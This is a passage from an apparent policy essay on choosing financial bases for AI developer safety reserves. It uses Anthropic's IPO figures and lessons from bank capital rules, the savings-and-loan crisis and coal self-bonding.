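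A stock market listing replaces these deals with a daily price, but estimates of a company's total value can still differ widely. Press reports in September mentioned a target of more than $2tn for Anthropic, and by early November the figure was $1.5tn. Observer calculated about $1.02tn at the top of the first price range, $78 a share, using only the shares that would be outstanding after the sale. The Associated Press put the company at roughly $1.75tn after its first day of trading, when the shares closed at about $97. Observer's figure implies about 13bn shares and the Associated Press's about 18bn, presumably because the larger count includes shares that employees and holders of convertible notes have a right to receive. On the smaller count, Anthropic was worth about $1.3tn at the end of that day.

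So a reserve of 1% of market value would have been either $13bn or $17.5bn on the same afternoon. A statute would also have to specify whether market value includes shares held by a company's own subsidiaries. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* notes that Anthropic issued a wholly owned subsidiary 847m shares, worth about $82bn at that day's close.

On the larger count, a 1% reserve would have been $9.7bn in May, about $15bn at the offer price and $17.5bn a day later. Thomas Terrats reported in Fortune that the shares fell below the offer price within a week. That fall would have released more than $2.5bn from the reserve. By 4 December, according to another Fortune report, the shares stood about 45% above the offer price, so Anthropic would have needed a reserve of almost $22bn, although its models were about as dangerous throughout. A rising share price also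 doesn't give a company any cash to put in a reserve unless it sells more shares.

The valuation could fall much further. Before the prospectus appeared, PitchBook, a financial data company, estimated that a $965bn valuation required between $345bn and $450bn of revenue in 2030. It also estimated that fair value would drop by 70% to 81% if less than 35% of revenue were left after the cost of serving customers. A 1% reserve would then shrink from $9.7bn to between $1.8bn and $2.9bn. A serious accident could have the same effect, reducing the required reserve just as victims began to claim compensation.

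### Losses that cost no cash

Profit is a worse base than market value, because a loss-making firm would owe nothing. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7bn for the first half of 2026, but its operating loss, the loss from running the business, was only $0.7bn. Most of the difference, $72.4bn, came from revaluing convertible notes and similar financing, according to IBTimes UK.

A convertible note is a loan that the lender can turn into shares. Suppose the example developer has $80bn of assets, $30bn of ordinary debts and $20bn of convertible notes. Its equity, the owners' share, is $30bn. If its share price triples, the right to convert is worth about $60bn, so the accounts show $60bn of notes and a $40bn loss. Equity falls to minus $10bn, and the firm would break any capital requirement because investors had become more optimistic about it. When the lenders convert, the notes disappear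 and equity rises to $50bn.

By June, revaluations made up $113.2bn of the $132.9bn that Anthropic had lost since its founding, according to thezvi. In the nine months to September, the revaluation charge was $94.3bn. OpenAI's accounts have a similar gap, with an operating loss of $20.9bn and a net loss of $60.4bn in the year that Cape Fear Advisors examined. A capital requirement for AI developers would need to count notes as equity if they must convert into shares, but should not do so if the firm may have to repay them in cash.

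Operating profit excludes the revaluations, but companies can easily shift it between quarters. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes Anthropic's third-quarter loss mainly to $5bn of short-term compute, and the donation charge was also recorded in that quarter. A rule that took 20% of operating profit would have raised $195m in the second quarter and nothing in the third. A company that wanted to avoid the rule could bring forward a purchase or a donation.

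### The missing total

Anthropic's first public prospectus, published on 26 October, gave no total for its compute commitments. IBTimes UK described the figure as redacted. National Law Review compared successive versions and found that every figure in the table had been blank since the first confidential draft in June, through five amendments. The table's categories changed between versions, which suggests that Anthropic was still working out how to classify its contracts.

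Outsiders' estimates of the missing total ranged from $518bn to $807bn because they counted different contracts. A report relayed in UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* gave $542bn to $567bn. On 2 November Anthropic filled in the table with $895.4bn, more than any of these estimates, and eight days later the total was $900.9bn. This excludes another $150bn to $175bn under arrangements with no fixed dollar amount.

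A regulator would need this number to decide whether a developer could afford a reserve or deserved a hardship exemption. The regulator would also need to know how much of the total the firm could cancel. The deadline for fresh accounts seems to have helped, because the company's June figures would have gone out of date on 13 November. A safety law could set a similar deadline that applies even without a share sale.

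### Comparing the bases

| Base | Recent change at Anthropic | How outsiders can check it | How a firm can distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Up 47% in one quarter | Audited accounts | Counting sales through partners before or after the partner's cut |
| Research spending | Up about fivefold in a year | Audited total, but the firm decides what goes in it | Relabelling research as customer service |
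| Compute in dollars | Up about 76% in one quarter | Invoices | Paying an affiliate too much or too little |
| Compute in operations | Not public | Equipment and usage records | Using chips that the regulator doesn't know about |
| Operating profit | From a $974m profit to a $567m loss | Audited accounts | Timing purchases, or changing how fast chips lose value |
| Equity | Cut by $94.3bn of revaluations in nine months | Audited accounts, after adjustments | Counting doubtful assets, or changing the type of financing |
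| Market value | Up 81% from May to the first day of trading | Share price, if the firm is listed | Special terms for new investors, or a different share count |

Revenue is the best financial base of these, but the law would have to specify the period. In September, Anthropic's revenue was $35bn over the previous 12 months and $68bn a year at the rate of its latest quarter. A 10% reserve would be $3.5bn on the first figure, $6.8bn on the second, and less than $0.5bn on the $4.6bn of revenue from the last full calendar year. For a firm growing this fast, the law should therefore use the most recent audited quarter, perhaps with a limit on how quickly the reserve must rise.

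Basing the reserve on revenue has one small advantage. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found were breaking its rules, and The Indian Express reports that it keeps earning from such customers while it investigates. Removing them sooner would slightly reduce a revenue-based reserve, whereas the company's market value might fall because of the lost sales.

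Research spending is a natural base for a minimum safety spending requirement, but the reported figure depends on how a firm divides its compute costs between research and serving customers. PitchBook initially estimated that Anthropic kept about 44% of its revenue after the cost of serving customers. Anthropic's prospectus later implied about 85%, apparently because far more of its compute went to research than outsiders had assumed. If professional analysts could be that wrong, a regulator shouldn't accept a firm's own division without seeing its usage records.

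The dollar value of compute also depends on prices. Part of the 76% rise came from the high price of short-term capacity, so a floor on dollar spending would have risen even if the company had run the same number of computations. Measuring compute in operations avoids this problem.

### Why outsiders misjudge banks

Banks pose the same problem. *Rating Banks* (Morgan, 2002) measured it by how often the two main credit rating agencies, Moody's and S&P, gave different ratings to the same bond, using 7,862 new American bonds from 1983 to 1993. If a firm's risks are easy to see, the agencies should usually agree. For bonds of similar risk, length and size, a split was about 18 percentage points more likely if the issuer was a bank. Gu (2011) found the same pattern in bonds from 1991 to 2010.

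The agencies disagreed mostly because of loans, which outsiders struggle to judge, and trading positions, which a bank can change quickly. A developer is similarly hard to follow if it can quickly shift thousands of chips from customers to a training run. The agencies agreed more about banks with more capital or more fixed assets, such as buildings. A capital requirement might therefore make a developer easier to judge as well as better able to absorb losses. But Morgan measured doubts about whether borrowers would repay, and outsiders know much less about the chance of an AI catastrophe.

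If outsiders can't judge the risk, a regulator may use the firm's own estimate. Germany tried this with large banks from 2007, under an international agreement that let them calculate the risk of their loans with their own models. Banks had to hold more capital against riskier loans, so they gained by reporting a low chance of default. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) tested whether this incentive affected the estimates. Banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, as supervisors approved each model, so two banks could estimate the same company's risk in the same year with only one bank's estimate determining its capital requirement.

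Both banks were estimating the company's chance of defaulting within a year, and the estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they affected capital requirements. Yet banks charged as much interest or more on loans where the estimates affected capital, so they seem to have understood the risk. The estimates were lowest at banks that were short of capital. Using actual defaults instead would have raised the capital required for these loans by €34.7bn, or 76%.

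Behn and colleagues found no significant change when an existing loan moved to the new system, but the models performed much worse on loans that banks made after the reform. Performance could worsen this way without anyone falsifying a number. Only large banks could afford the models, and they expanded their lending by about 9% relative to smaller banks.

The bank-style reserve proposed for AI would create a similar incentive. Moving to a lower tier would free billions of dollars, so a developer's staff would have reason to prefer tests that put its models there. Supervisors can require a bank to hold extra capital when they suspect that its model understates risk. Beyer and Kund examine this practice in Europe in *Severity over quantity. Drivers of supervisory capital add-ons in internal ratings-based models*. An AI regulator would need the same power. It could also look for the equivalent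 of the interest rates, such as a developer reporting that a model is low-risk while withholding it from most of its own staff.

### When regulators accept doubtful assets

American savings and loans, which took deposits and lent the money as mortgages, failed in large numbers in the 1980s. High interest rates had made their old fixed-rate mortgages worth much less than the deposits that funded them. By the end of 1982, 415 were insolvent, excluding intangible assets. Closing them would have cost about $25bn, but their insurance fund had $6.3bn, according to *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the FDIC, the agency that insures bank deposits.

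Regulators encouraged healthy firms to take over failed ones by letting them count the failed firm's shortfall as an asset. Suppose a failed firm owes depositors $100,000 and holds a loan now worth $80,000. The buyer pays nothing and takes on the $20,000 shortfall, which it records as $20,000 of "goodwill". Regulators let the buyer count this goodwill towards its required capital. The Federal Circuit, an appeals court, described this treatment as a substitute for a cash payment from the insurance fund.

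Goodwill rose from $7.9bn in June 1982 to $22bn in December 1983, when it made up 67% of the industry's regulatory capital. Capital excluding goodwill was about $4bn, against $814bn of assets. Regulators had also cut the minimum capital requirement from 5% of insured deposits to 3%. They kept a 20-year phase-in for new firms and let all firms calculate the requirement on a five-year average of deposits. The FDIC reports that a new firm could start with $2m and reach $1.3bn of assets within a year, when a 3% requirement without these allowances would have been nearly $40m. The crisis eventually cost about $160bn. Goodwill was only one cause, alongside weak supervision and new lending powers, but it let insolvent firms stay open while the losses grew.

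An average could be misleading for AI companies, which grow much faster. Anthropic's average annual revenue over the five years to the end of 2025 would be about $1bn, and the company now earns more than that every week.

In 1989 Congress stopped savings and loans from counting goodwill towards their capital requirements. Three that had relied on the government's promise that they could count it sued for breach, and won in the US Supreme Court. Officials had seized two of them for missing the new requirement, and the third survived by raising private money. If an AI developer failed, a regulator could be tempted to make a similar promise, letting a rival take over the developer's weights and staff and count them towards its own capital requirement, because this would cost the government nothing at the time.

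Coal companies got even easier terms. American law requires a mining company to guarantee the cost of restoring the land, and some states let strong firms do this with a "self-bond", a promise backed by their own finances. To qualify, a firm needed an A credit rating, a net worth of $10m, or $20m of fixed assets in the United States, among other conditions. Self-bonds also could not exceed a quarter of the firm's tangible net worth, according to EHS Daily Advisor. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, according to thezvi, which is far below A, but the other two thresholds are very low for a company of its size.

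Three of the largest coal companies filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and 2016, and taxpayers nearly had to pay for the clean-up (Wyoming Public Media, 2018). GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018) found that officials struggled to judge companies' finances and decide which ones qualified to self-bond, or guarantee their own clean-up costs. Officials also struggled to get a replacement guarantee once a company no longer qualified, because by then it was a bad risk. Of the energy and mining industries whose financial guarantees GAO had reviewed, only coal allowed self-bonds, and GAO suggested that Congress end the practice.

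### Which remedies would help

Segregated cash is the easiest reserve to check, because a trustee can confirm the balance in a day. The law has to define cash narrowly, though. Anthropic reported $146.6bn of liquidity in September, but that included unused bank credit lines, which a firm in trouble may be unable to draw on. The rule should also exclude shares in other AI companies, which would lose value in the same slump. Segregating cash doesn't determine how much a firm should hold, so it works best when the requirement is a fixed amount or a share of revenue.

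An outside bond is only as reliable as the insurer behind it. IEEFA, a research group that has long criticised the coal industry's finances, reports that insurers backed $8bn, or 76%, of coal clean-up guarantees. IEEFA adds that GAO raised doubts about whether they could all pay in a sharper downturn. For AI, the law should bar any guarantor that owns a large stake in the developer or sells it chips. That would rule out some of the richest potential guarantors, including Google, Microsoft and Broadcom.

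A compute-based rule avoids most of the valuation problem because it counts the operations Anthropic runs on a chip, regardless of who owns the chip or what it would sell for. This is a strong reason to set a spending floor in operations, despite the difficulty of deciding which operations count as safety research. The approach doesn't work for a reserve, which has to compensate victims with money.

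Public listing has reduced this opacity more than any other remedy so far. Within a month, investors learned how much Anthropic owed, how little of its compute served customers and how much of its loss was an accounting charge. But listing rules are meant to protect investors and didn't require Anthropic to publish its safety spending or how it divided its research compute. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI has put off its listing until after 2026, so the public knows its finances mainly from leaks.

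Lawmakers could instead require the same short form from every large developer each quarter. It would list:

- revenue before and after partners' cuts;
- total operations, split between customers, capability research and safety;
- cash that no one else has a claim on;
- commitments, with the part the firm can cancel shown separately;
- payments to any supplier that owns its shares or lends it money.

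The companies already have most of these figures, and an auditor could check all of them except the research split against outside records. The form would not show what a developer is worth, but none of the better bases for the requirements depends on that number.
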